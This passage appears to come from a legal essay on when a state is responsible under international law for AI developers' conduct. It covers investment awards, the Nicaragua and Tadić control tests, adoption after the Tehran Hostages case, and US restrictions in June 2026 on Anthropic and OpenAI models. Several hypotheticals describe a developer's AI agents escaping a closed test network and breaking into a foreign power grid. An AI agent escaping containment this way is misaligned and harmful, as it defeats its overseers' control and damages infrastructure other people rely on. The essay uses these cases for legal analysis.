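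Even in Maffezini, the tribunal decided the merits by examining SODIGA's acts one at a time, not by relying on ownership. It treated the company's advice about the cost of the plant as ordinary business, for which Spain was not responsible. But a SODIGA official had moved 30 million pesetas from Maffezini's personal account, without his consent, as a "loan" to the project. The tribunal regarded this transfer as part of SODIGA's public functions and held Spain responsible.

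In Jan de Nul v. Egypt (2008), Belgian dredging companies claimed that the Suez Canal Authority had misled them when it invited bids to deepen the canal. The tribunal found that the authority was legally separate from the Egyptian state and not one of its organs. The authority met the first condition of Article 5 because it had governmental powers, such as setting and collecting charges from ships. It did not meet the second, despite the canal's public importance, because it had sought bids and managed the contract as any commercial customer might.

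Hamester v. Ghana (2010) reached the same result. A German company had a cocoa-processing venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board, which regulates the country's cocoa trade and also does business in it. When they disagreed over prices, the board stopped delivering beans. The tribunal asked whether the board had used its regulatory powers in the dispute, and concluded that it had acted only as a business partner. It also rejected the idea that an act counts as the state's because it serves a general public purpose.

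This last point would be a problem for a government that wanted to treat a rival's AI company as part of the rival state. The government would probably cite speeches and strategy papers that describe AI leadership as a national mission. But neither tribunal thought a national mission was enough to make an entity part of the state, even though cocoa exports and the Suez Canal are national missions too.

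Lawyers have to be careful about applying these awards to the use of force. The International Court of Justice held in the Bosnian case that attribution rules do not change with the kind of wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise, which suggests that the awards are relevant. But Viñuales notes that the court seems reluctant to adopt investment tribunals' interpretations of general international law, and one tribunal has warned against assuming that the standards match. In Bayindir v. Pakistan, a construction company complained that Pakistan's highway authority had terminated its contract. The tribunal found that neither Article 4 nor Article 5 applied, but it still attributed the termination to Pakistan under the separate rule on direction and control, because General Musharraf, who then ruled the country, had cleared it. The tribunal added that foreign armed intervention might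 require a different level of control, so a leader's permission may not be enough to justify the use of force in self-defense, even if it is enough to make a state liable for ending a contract.

A company can be treated as separate from the state even when the state owns all of it. In Beijing Urban v. Yemen, Yemen argued that a Chinese construction company was really the Chinese state and so could not use a tribunal meant for private investors. The tribunal accepted that the company was publicly funded and wholly state-owned, but let the claim proceed because the company was neither acting as the government's agent nor performing an essentially governmental function. Viñuales points out that this test determines who may bring a claim, not whether a state is responsible for a company's conduct. The case is still a reason not to assume that everything a Chinese state company does is an act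 of China.

### Three ways a government might run frontier AI

Suppose civil servants in a ministry's laboratory train a model. The training is the state's act, and so is any decision to copy the model, connect it to the internet or release it. If staff on duty disobey orders and use the model to launch an attack, the attack is also the state's act under Article 7. But if an engineer stole the model and sold it to a criminal gang, the sale would be his private act. The laboratory's poor security would still be the state's conduct, and might breach a separate duty.

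Attribution is harder when a private company runs a classified model for a defense ministry. If officers use the model to choose targets, the choice is the state's act under Article 4. If the company's own staff choose the targets or break into foreign networks, Article 5 may apply, because few people would deny that fighting is a governmental function. But the law must also have empowered the company to do it. On a strict reading, a statute or regulation must grant the power, and an ordinary purchasing contract is not enough. Others would accept a contract that a statute authorizes. The Commission's example of private prison guards gives this view some support, because the guards may work under a contract, although court sentences and prison regulations define what they may do. If Article 5 does not apply, the victim can still try to prove that the ministry instructed the company.

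Much of the company's work would not qualify under either reading. Any supplier might repair servers, fix software and send invoices. Training the company's next commercial model is even further from the ministry's work, although the same engineers may do it and profits from the defense contract may help pay for it.

Popular and legal ideas of the state differ most over nationalization. A government can take over a developer by dissolving the company and moving its staff and computers into a ministry. The developer is then an organ of the state, and its training runs are the state's acts. Or the government can buy all the shares and leave the company in place, with its own board, budget and contracts. The purchase is an act of the state, and so is any vote a minister casts as shareholder, but the company's training runs are not, unless the government uses its shares to order them. *State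 responsibility for acts of SOEs*, an article from the Berne Union (an association of export credit insurers), treats how far a state-owned enterprise is integrated into the state's own structure as the relevant question.

Parliament might also choose an intermediate arrangement, keeping a publicly owned developer separate but empowering it to requisition chips from other firms or inspect their datacenters. Seizing a competitor's chips would then be an act of the state under Article 5. Using those chips for training would be harder to classify. If the statute made the company solely responsible for building military AI and answerable to the defense minister for each project, a tribunal might see the training itself as an exercise of public authority. The reasoning in Jan de Nul and Hamester weighs against this, because private companies can build models without any special legal power. But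 neither case involved a company that the law had put in charge of part of national defense.

Attribution depends on the developer's legal status when it acted, as it did with the Scorpions. If a private developer trains a dangerous model in March and the government absorbs the company in June, the training remains private conduct, but a decision to deploy the model in July is the state's. Article 11 could make the training the state's conduct too, but only if the government acknowledged and adopted it as its own, which takes more than buying the company. If the government later sold the laboratory to private investors, the state would remain responsible for what the laboratory had done as a state organ, but that former status would not make the state responsible for the new owners' conduct.

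These rules give a government some reason to prefer owning shares in a developer to taking it over completely, since shares can give it influence without making it responsible for everything the developer does. Baetens raises the general worry that countries could be using state-owned companies to get around their obligations. The complete dependence test covers the most blatant cases, but a company whose board sometimes refuses the minister would probably fall outside it.

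## State orders and effective control: the Nicaragua test

When a company carries out a government request that its board could have refused, the state can be responsible for that act, while the company remains separate from the state and its other work remains private. Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets out this rule, and lawyers read it together with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the contras. The United States had paid two groups to attack Nicaragua, and the court attributed only one group's conduct to the United States.

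### American support for the contras

After finding that the contras were not equivalent to a state organ, the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States was responsible for specific acts of theirs. Nicaragua accused them of killing prisoners and civilians, and of torture, rape and kidnapping. It argued that these were American acts because the United States had devised the contras' strategy and directed their tactics.

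The United States gave the contras extensive support. Press reports that Nicaragua cited put the initial funds at $19.5 million, with another $19 million late in 1981, and Congress allowed up to $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year. The contras grew from about 500 fighters in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The United States gave them information about the Nicaraguan army's movements, communications networks, radar coverage and supply aircraft. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, swore in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the main group's political leaders and general staff. He also swore that the CIA had pressed the contras to seize territory, and had told them in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops but in 1984 to destroy them. The CIA wrote them a manual on psychological warfare that advised "neutralizing" judges and officials in front of the local population.

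The court accepted that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers, but not that every operation followed an American plan. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that each offensive came after a new round of American money. The court replied that the contras may have needed the money to attack, but this did not show that the United States had provided it to start a particular offensive or had planned that offensive. A government that gave a developer computing power shortly before a training run could make the same argument.

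In paragraph 115 of the judgment, the Court went further and held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations would not by itself make their acts attributable to the United States. Nor would general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States. The contras could have murdered and tortured people without American control, so the United States would be responsible for those acts only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. Since nobody had proved such control, the contras remained responsible for their own crimes. The United States was responsible for what its own officials had done, such as arming the contras and giving them the manual.

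A state could choose the targets and plan the operation yet still not be responsible, perhaps because Nicaragua was complaining about atrocities at this point in the case. A plan to attack a police station doesn't show who decided to shoot the prisoners afterwards. If Nicaragua had been complaining about the attack itself, proof that American officers had chosen the station, planned the raid and sent the men would have come close to proving control of that act. But the judgment does not expressly draw this distinction, so a government whose officials had suggested targets to a company's hackers could still cite paragraph 115 in its defense.

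### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

Early in 1984, mines exploded in and around the Nicaraguan ports of El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino, injuring people and damaging ships. President Reagan told a television interviewer that Nicaraguan rebels had planted them. The court found that he had authorized a government agency to lay the mines, and that people "in the pay and acting on the instructions of that agency" had laid them while American agents supervised and supplied the operation. The CIA apparently called these people "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". Nicaragua said they came from other Latin American countries and did not belong to the contras.

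The court also attributed to the United States several raids on ports, oil installations and a naval base. In one raid, in October 1983, attackers destroyed five oil tanks at Corinto, and many people had to leave their homes. The CIA supplied a mother ship for the raids, and the American government provided speedboats, guns and ammunition. American agents helped plan and direct the raids but left most of the execution to the paid men. There was no proof that American military personnel took a direct part, but the court did not require such proof to attribute the raids to the United States.

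Claims about two other attacks failed for lack of evidence. One concerned a light aircraft that attacked Managua's airport in September 1983, for which a contra group claimed responsibility. A press report indicated that the group had bought the plane from the CIA, but nothing showed that the CIA had planned the raid or that its personnel had taken part. The court left this attack out of its findings against the United States. Providing the means of an attack was not the same as sending the attackers, which weakens any argument that a developer's conduct is attributable to its home state because that state supplied the chips.

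### Instructions, direction and control

In its commentary on Article 8, the International Law Commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives. A victim needs to prove only one, but it must relate to the conduct the victim complains of.

The simplest case under Article 8 is when a state instructs private people to do something and they do it, as with the "volunteers" whom governments sometimes send to fight in a neighboring country. The task doesn't have to be governmental, unlike under Article 5, which covers bodies with governmental powers. Article 8 can apply when a company cuts off a customer because a ministry told it to, even though that is a commercial act.

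Direction and control involve a closer and usually longer relationship than instructions do. The Commission requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct was an integral part of it. Acts on the fringes of the operation that escaped the state's control do not count. The Commission doesn't explain clearly where direction ends and control begins. Kubo Mačák, a legal scholar who has applied Article 8 to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. If so, an official who guided a company's hackers from week to week might be directing them even if he had no power to make them stop. If direction only counts as part of effective control, the victim would also have to prove that he had that power.

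This test, unlike complete dependence, applies to each operation separately. In its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice required proof that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation" in which the violations occurred. Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts at different times and places, the court should consider control over the whole campaign. The court refused to relax the test for genocide and rejected the looser "overall control" test adopted by the Yugoslavia tribunal. It found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the Srebrenica massacres.

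A rival state might make an argument about AI similar to Bosnia's failed one, treating every step in developing a frontier model as part of one national project. Those steps include a long main training run, further training to shape the model's behavior, safety tests and a release, and different people may decide on each. Under the court's approach, the rival would have to identify the step it complains of and show that the home state ordered or controlled that step.

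The choice between instructions and control also matters when private people act unlawfully while working for a state. In the Commission's view, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not normally take the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Its responsibility then depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even if they ignored particular instructions.

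Suppose an intelligence agency asks a developer to test its AI agents on a closed copy of a power company's network, and the agents get out and break into a real one abroad. If the agency only asked for the test and left the developer to run it, the agency can argue that the break-in was not part of the task. That defense is much weaker if the agency's officers ran the test and decided how to contain the agents.

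### The orders of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026, with safeguards to stop people from using its most dangerous cyber abilities. Claude Mythos 5, which went to fewer customers, was the same model with some safeguards removed. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Anthropic argued that such a broad order left it no choice, and disabled both models for everyone that night.

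The directive's legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model, but does not name the statute or regulation. Export control law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", which would explain how the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

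Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. It argued that the technique was narrow and would draw similar abilities out of other public models, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected government organizations on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable 5 came back on July 1, but now blocked some cybersecurity queries and passed them to a weaker model.

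OpenAI received a request instead of an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model...*, report that the company submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback.

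OpenAI presented this as voluntary cooperation and said it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". A June 2 executive order had told agencies to design a scheme for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models, but the scheme did not exist yet. The request therefore had no obvious legal force, although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making government clearance the "long-term default". The White House cleared the models for public release on July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

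Some of this conduct is easy to attribute to the United States. The directive was the act of a government department. Anthropic cut off foreign users on the department's instructions, so a foreign government whose hospitals had relied on Fable 5 could treat the cutoff as an American act. The department had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, so doing so was the company's decision, unless one accepts its argument that it could not comply any other way.

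The OpenAI case is less clear. Article 8 does not require instructions to be legally binding, since volunteers can act on a state's instructions too. OpenAI could argue that it made a business decision after negotiations, because it thought a limited preview was the quickest way to a full release. A court might ask whether OpenAI would have limited the release without the request. Altman reportedly told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, which suggests that it would not have done so.

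Neither finding would help a rival state that fears these models, because withholding a model from customers is not an attack. The rival objects to the companies building the models, so it would have to argue that a government able to stop a release also controls development.

### Whether a power to stop a release is control over the work

Such a power does affect what a company builds. A frontier model is expensive, and no developer wants to finish one that it can't sell. After June 12, every American developer knew that the government could take a model off the market within hours, and had a reason to ask officials in advance which abilities would cause trouble. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Anthropic order also affected development more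 directly, because it barred foreign employees from using the company's newest models, which would make it hard for them to help improve those models.

The government's influence also had no clear limits. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, also complained of informal licensing with no firm limits on state power. A rival state could argue that when officials have this much discretion, a company will treat their hints as instructions.

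Officials who can veto a company's work can use that power to direct it. Suppose they examine a model every month during training and let the work continue only if the model has become better at breaking into foreign networks. Although they formally only grant or refuse permission, they have set the goal and made the company pursue it, so a court would have good reason to find that they directed the training.

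Nothing like this appears in the accounts of June 2026. The officials they describe wanted fewer people to have access to the models and stronger safeguards against misuse. They did not choose the training data or ask for more powerful hacking tools. The timing is also a problem for the rival. The June order about access cannot have directed the training, because the companies had already built the models and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days.

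The Nicaragua judgment supports the same conclusion, because the threat to cut off the contras' aid mattered only to the extent that officials had used it to control them. In June 2026 the government used its power over the two developers to control distribution rather than training. For later models, a rival could try to show that officials had begun to use the threat of a ban to decide what companies trained. The rival would need evidence about a particular training run, because the court requires control of each operation.

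A broader rule would also have odd results. Governments can ground an aircraft or ban a drug, but nobody concludes that aircraft makers and drug companies act for the state when they design new products. If a veto counted as control, a government that checked dangerous models before release would become responsible for its developers' work and might expose itself to a claim of self-defense, while one that left its developers unchecked would answer only for any failure of its own to prevent harm.

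Anthropic's disputes with the government make it even harder to believe that the government controls its research. In February the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and by June it was challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk", as Kahn reports. The United States would still be responsible for an act that Anthropic carried out on US orders, because a state can have effective control over one operation even if it and the company disagree about everything else. But a rival state claiming that officials were secretly directing the company's training runs would have to explain why those officials could not get it to accept the Pentagon's contract terms.

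### A system built to a ministry's order

Suppose a defense ministry writes a specification for a system that can shut down the power grid of a named country. It hires a private developer, supplies details of the grid's control software, sets the tests the system must pass, and has its officers approve each stage. The developer is building the system on the state's instructions, so its work on the system counts as the state's conduct under Article 8, even though private investors own the company and no official writes any of the code. The ministry is in much the same position as the CIA when it had the Nicaraguan ports mined.

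This attribution covers only what the ministry ordered. If the developer meets the specification by adapting a model it had already trained for commercial customers, the adaptation is the state's act but the original training is not. The developer's next commercial model is not the state's act either, even if its engineers use what they learned on the military project.

There would still be no armed attack, but the specification would help as evidence of a plan, since it names a target and describes the damage the state intends. The victim would then have to show that the ministry was about to use the system, not only that it wanted the ability to do so.

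If the company's engineers launch the system because the ministry told them to, the attack counts as the state's, just as if the ministry's own officers had launched it. If a company executive launches it without permission, to settle a private quarrel, the ministry can argue that it ordered the company to build the weapon, not to fire it. That argument would be weaker if ministry officers were supervising the engineers and controlling access to the system at the time, because a state with effective control of an operation is responsible for it even when the people carrying it out disobey orders.

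### Adopting a company's conduct afterwards

Even when a state had no part in an act, it can later make the act its own under Article 11. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's 1980 decision in the Tehran Hostages case.

On November 4, 1979, militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, congratulated them that evening, but the court still did not think they had been acting for Iran when they attacked. Iran was responsible at that stage for its own failure to protect the embassy. Later that month Khomeini decreed that the embassy would stay occupied, and most of the hostages captive, until the United States handed over the deposed Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities endorsed this policy and carried it out. The court held that Khomeini and these authorities, by approving the occupation and deciding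 to continue it, had made it an act of the Iranian state.

The International Law Commission based Article 11 partly on this case. Under its commentary, a state must adopt an act clearly and unequivocally, in words or by conduct, and support or endorsement alone is not enough. A government can adopt only part of what someone did. It can also accept responsibility for an act it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, although few governments would want to while a rival was looking for a reason to attack them.

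A state would not meet this standard by praising a model. A president who calls a company's new system a triumph for the nation is expressing approval, as Khomeini did on the first evening. Licensing the model would not be enough either, since a license permits the company to do something as its own business. The White House's clearance of GPT-5.6 for release was an act of the United States, but it did not make OpenAI's release of the model a state act.

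Deploying a model is a harder question, because a government that uses the model benefits from the company's earlier work. The Commission mentions the capture of Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, by a group of Israelis in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government was involved, but Israel kept Eichmann and put him on trial. The Commission thinks this may be an example of adoption. Israel, however, was prolonging the captivity that the kidnappers had begun, while the training of a finished model is over. The government is responsible for how it uses the model, but using it does not amount to claiming the training as its own, just as an army that buys a factory's trucks does not adopt the factory's labor practices.

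Taking over a training run before it finishes would be closer to adoption. In an arbitration over lighthouse concessions, a tribunal held Greece liable for a breach that Crete had begun before becoming part of Greece, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach. A government that seized a half-trained model, declared it a national project and continued the training would be responsible for everything after the takeover. If the government had clearly adopted the whole project, a tribunal might also attribute the earlier work to it.

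Article 11 would matter far more if the company's system had already attacked someone. Suppose a test goes wrong, and a developer's agents break into a foreign country's power grid and cause a blackout. If the home government orders the company to withdraw the agents and helps restore the power, it has not adopted the attack as its own. But if it announces that the agents will keep the power off until the other country lifts its trade sanctions, it is doing what Iran did with the embassy. The blackout then becomes the state's act, and if the harm is grave enough, the victim can claim an armed attack by that state, even though the state neither built nor launched the system.

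What the victim may do depends partly on when the state adopts the conduct. The Commission sees good reason to give a clear adoption retroactive effect, which helps a victim seeking compensation for the whole episode. Self-defense, however, depends on whether force is still necessary. A government that takes credit for a blackout a month after the power has returned may owe reparation for all of it, but its statement doesn't show that the victim needs to use force now. The hostages in Tehran were still captive in April 1980, when American forces tried to rescue them. The United States reported the failed mission to the Security Council as self-defense under Article 51. The court expressed concern that the mission took place while the judges were preparing their judgment, but did not rule on whether it was lawful.

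## Overall control: the Tadić test

Under the effective control test, a government can avoid responsibility for violence abroad by paying an armed group and helping plan its campaign, but leaving the orders for each operation to the group's commanders. In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal adopted a looser test, overall control, under which the government would still be responsible. If that test covered companies, a state that financed a frontier developer and helped set its plans might be responsible for everything the developer did.

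### The question in the Tadić case

The test comes from a 1999 appeal judgment of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims in the Prijedor area of Bosnia in 1992. The trial judges had acquitted him of several "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of war victims, and the prosecution appealed. Grave breaches can occur only in an international conflict. After the Yugoslav army formally left Bosnia on May 19, 1992, the war looked like an internal one between Bosnia's government and Bosnian Serbs. It was still international only if the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf.

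The judges therefore had to classify a war, not decide whether Yugoslavia owed reparation. They turned to the law of state responsibility because they could not find an answer in the laws of war. Under the Third Geneva Convention, irregular fighters can be lawful combatants if they "belong" to a party to the conflict. The judges took this to mean that the party controls them, but found no rule on how much control it needs. They rejected the prosecution's argument that they should ignore state responsibility and require only a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia. They reasoned that a court must first decide when people without official status are acting for a state, whether it is classifying a war or ruling on state responsibility, and that logically the conditions must be the same in both cases.

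### Money, weapons and a share in the planning

The judges accepted that effective control suited some cases, but saw no reason to require it in all of them. A lone saboteur makes his own decisions, so a state's general authority over him is weak evidence of who wanted a particular act. But a member of an armed group normally follows its rules and obeys its leader, so the judges thought a state that controls such a group as a whole should be responsible for what the group does.

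Under the Tadić test, the group must be organized and have a chain of command. The state must support the group, for example with money, training and equipment, and must also help organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state does not have to choose targets, plan every operation or order any crime. Overall control is therefore much easier to prove than effective control of each operation.

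Supporting a group without helping to plan its actions does not meet the test. The judges noted that some states had given money, weapons or bases to the Palestine Liberation Organization, South Africa's African National Congress and the Namibian independence movement SWAPO. Even the governments fighting these movements had not attributed the movements' acts to the states that helped them.

A state with overall control of a group is responsible for any misconduct by the group, including acts the state forbade. The judges compared this with the rule for a state's own soldiers. In 1926, for example, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican soldiers under orders to protect Americans from a mob joined in killing them.

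The Bosnian Serb army met the test. When the Yugoslav army withdrew, it left its Bosnian Serb soldiers behind with their equipment, mostly under the same officers. Belgrade kept paying officers' salaries, and the Yugoslav army directed and supervised operations. The judges concluded that these were not two separate armies "in any genuine sense". The International Court of Justice found the same army more independent, but it was considering July 1995, three years later.

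The judges also required more extensive evidence of control when a group acted outside the territory of the state that supposedly controlled it, and thought control was easier to establish when a neighboring state was using the group to gain territory. They did not have to consider cyberattacks, whose perpetrators may never leave their own country.

### People who are not part of an armed group

The judges kept a stricter rule for individuals and for groups without a military organization. The state must have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. One of their examples is a private person whom a state engages to blow up a power station in another country.

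They found the same approach in earlier decisions, including Short v. Iran (1987). Armed revolutionaries had ordered an American to leave Iran. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which hears claims arising from the 1979 revolution, did not hold Iran responsible. Ayatollah Khomeini's speeches had been hostile to Americans, but he had not specifically called for their expulsion. A president's speeches about defeating a rival in AI would be equally weak evidence that a company had attacked the rival on the president's instructions.

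The judges were less strict about people who commit a wrong while carrying out a lawful task for the state. If a government hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat and he mistreats the diplomat, the state is responsible because it asked him to do the job. This goes further than the International Law Commission's view of lawful instructions. On the tribunal's reasoning, a state could be responsible if AI agents that a developer was testing for its intelligence agency escaped and broke into a foreign power company's network, even if the developer ran the test alone. A government's AI contractors may have more reason to worry about this rule than about overall control, since it does not require a military organization. But the judges supported it only by analogy with officials who exceed their powers.

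The Tadić appeals judges also described people who become part of the state's apparatus through their actual conduct. Pieter Menten, a Dutchman, had no formal place in the German forces in occupied Poland, but he wore a German uniform, worked as an interpreter for a special unit and was present at its killings. A Dutch court treated him as a functionary of the enemy. A developer's engineers who worked inside a military cyber command and took part in its attacks might likewise count as part of that command, but this would not make their employer's other work the state's.

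### The International Court's answer

The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) sets out the court's reasons and then criticizes them. The court did not feel bound by the tribunal's view, because the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. The court also disagreed that logic requires the same test for state responsibility and for whether a conflict is international. A state might be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for every crime that its allies commit. The court left open whether overall control was the right test for classifying conflicts.

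The court's main objection was that the test makes states responsible for too much. In its view, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, including that of people acting on its behalf. A state's help in planning a group's campaign does not show that the group was acting for the state each time the group committed a crime.

The distinction between classifying a war and assigning responsibility could matter to self-defense. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the Tadić appeal, thought the issue was whether Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb army, which he considered separate from whether Yugoslavia was responsible for the army's breaches of the laws of war. He would have accepted a more flexible kind of control for the use of force. A state that claims self-defense against a company's attack might borrow his argument, since it too wants to show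 that another state used force through somebody else. Cassese regarded the ban on force as the most important prohibition in international law, and thought it would be illogical to require less proof for a breach of it than for some breaches of the laws of war. The International Court of Justice did not rule on self-defense in the Bosnian case, so a state relying on Shahabuddeen's argument would have no precedent from the court to support it.

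### Whether earlier cases support the test

Antonio Cassese was defending his own work, since he had sat on the Tadić appeal bench (ICTY, *Tadic Case*, 1999). He complained that the International Court of Justice had cited no state practice for effective control when it announced the test in 1986. The International Law Commission then relied on that judgment, and in 2007 the court relied on both the Commission and its own earlier judgment. He argued that, to refute the tribunal, the court should have examined the cases the tribunal had cited.

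The circularity is a weakness in the court's reasoning, but the tribunal's cases are not strong either. In the Yeager case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible when revolutionary guards forced an American out of the country in February 1979, without asking whether anyone had ordered it. Marko Milanović, a scholar of international law, objected that the guards were doing the government's work, which is a separate ground of attribution. Cassese replied that the claims tribunal had found that the guards acted for Iran and were under its control. Both readings find some support in the passage the ICTY quoted from the award, which states that the guards were acting on the new government's behalf, "or at least exercised elements of governmental authority" while the official authorities were absent.

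In Loizidou v. Turkey, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus. Cassese admitted that the judges had inferred Turkey's control over those authorities from its army's control of the territory. The tribunal also cited a German court's conviction of a Bosnian Serb, but that court too was deciding whether the conflict was international. These cases show that courts do not always require proof of specific orders, but they do not clearly establish that support and general planning are enough. None of them concerns a company's commercial work.

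Cassese's practical argument is more persuasive. Terrorist groups work in small cells and keep their contacts with governments secret, so a victim could rarely prove that a state had ordered a particular attack, though it might be able to prove that the state had armed the group and helped plan its campaign. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, dissenting in the Bosnian case, warned that the court's test lets states pursue criminal policies through others without being directly responsible.

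*In Search of Lost Crime*, Rowe's 2025 student note in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, argues that the International Court of Justice should adopt the overall control test during armed conflict and keep effective control for everything else. Rowe believes the change would discourage governments from using armed groups as proxies, and he points out that other institutions already use the test. *Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) lists 14 criminal court decisions on this kind of control between 1995 and 2017, including two in the Tadić case.

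The number of decisions is weaker support for Rowe than it seems, because criminal courts usually need the test to classify a conflict, a use that the International Court of Justice did not reject. Even the tribunal's digest, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, presents overall control as a rule on when a conflict is international. Two of Rowe's other examples give him stronger support. A UN working group applied the test when it attributed the South Lebanon Army's actions to Israel. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross endorsed overall control for classifying conflicts, "including for the purpose of attribution".

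Under Rowe's limit, the test would not apply to most AI development, which takes place in peacetime. The limit would also make a surprise attack by a company hard to classify. In Tadić, a war was already under way, and the judges only had to decide what kind it was. If a company's system suddenly disabled a foreign power grid, the victim might have to show that a state was behind the company before it could say that an international armed conflict existed. Rowe's proposal leaves unclear which test the victim should use to show that.

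### What a state would have to plan

A developer with a board, managers and internal rules is organized and hierarchical. A government might also supply much of the developer's funding and computing power. But an ordinary developer trains models and sells access to them, so it has no military activity for the government to help plan.

The Tadić judgment is not entirely consistent on whether overall control is enough for a company. In one paragraph the judges applied that test to armed forces and "any other hierarchically organised group", but elsewhere they required specific instructions for any group that is "not militarily organised". An ordinary company fits both descriptions. The stricter rule is the better reading for a company, because the judges defined overall control by the state's part in military planning and explained it with examples of soldiers, militias and rebels. On that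 reading, Tadić would help a rival state little in a complaint about a developer's training run, because the rival would still have to prove that the home state gave instructions for the run or later approved it.

The test fits better if the developer has a unit that attacks foreign networks. Suppose a defense ministry funds the unit and gives it stolen passwords. Each year the two agree which countries to focus on and divide the work between the unit and the ministry's own hackers. The unit then shuts down a foreign power grid without telling the ministry. The attack counts as the state's under overall control, because the ministry supported the unit and helped plan its campaign. Under effective control, the ministry can answer that it neither ordered nor controlled that operation.

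Rowe offers some support for treating such a unit as an armed group, because he includes private military companies such as Russia's Wagner Group in that category. Being a business is therefore no obstacle. A group of hackers with no weapons in the ordinary sense is less obviously military, although its attacks might do as much damage as bombs. The victim would also have to decide whether the group is the hacking unit or the whole company. Since a state answers for any misconduct of a group under its overall control, choosing the whole company would make even the sales team's misconduct attributable to the state. Choosing the unit makes more sense because the ministry planned only that unit's work.

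Other kinds of government planning would not meet the test. A ministry might allocate scarce chips among developers, agree on a research program with them and tell them which foreign markets to avoid. This would give it considerable influence over their business, but not over any military campaign.

### If funding and general planning were enough

Without the word "military", which some might argue is out of date, the test would make a state responsible for any company it heavily finances and whose general plans it helps to make. Most large defense contractors' conduct would then be attributable to their governments. A navy may be a shipyard's only important customer, pay for new docks, decide years in advance which ships it wants and review progress every month. Under the broader test, a bribe that the shipyard's managers paid to a foreign official to win an export order would be an act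 of the state, and so would a chemical spill from the yard into a river that flows across the border.

This version would also bypass the other attribution rules. The investment tribunals that considered the Suez Canal Authority and the Ghana Cocoa Board asked whether each body had used governmental powers in the dispute. They would hardly have needed to ask if public support and a part in general planning were enough. The state would be responsible for almost everything a company did, even if the company could refuse the minister's requests and so was not completely dependent on the state. The International Court of Justice's objection that overall control makes states responsible for too much is much stronger here than it was for the Bosnian Serb army, which existed to fight a war that Belgrade supported.

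Supporters of a broader test could limit it to the kind of activity the state helped plan. The navy would answer for the shipyard's work on warships, but not for the bribe. This rule is more sensible, but it would also make an ordinary training run attributable to the state if officials had paid for much of it and helped set the company's research program. Neither the Tadić judgment nor Cassese's defense of it extends attribution that far. A rival that relied on this rule would be proposing new law, and would still have to show that the training was an armed attack.

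## State money, shares and contracts

When a ministry pays a company, the payment is the state's own act, so a rival can complain about it without having to attribute the company's conduct to the state. A rival that cannot show that the home state ordered or controlled a developer's work might therefore complain about the money, arguing that a state that finances a dangerous project is taking part in it. The leading judgment on such arguments is again the Nicaragua case, where a state had given rebels money and weapons.

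### Arms and money in the Nicaragua case

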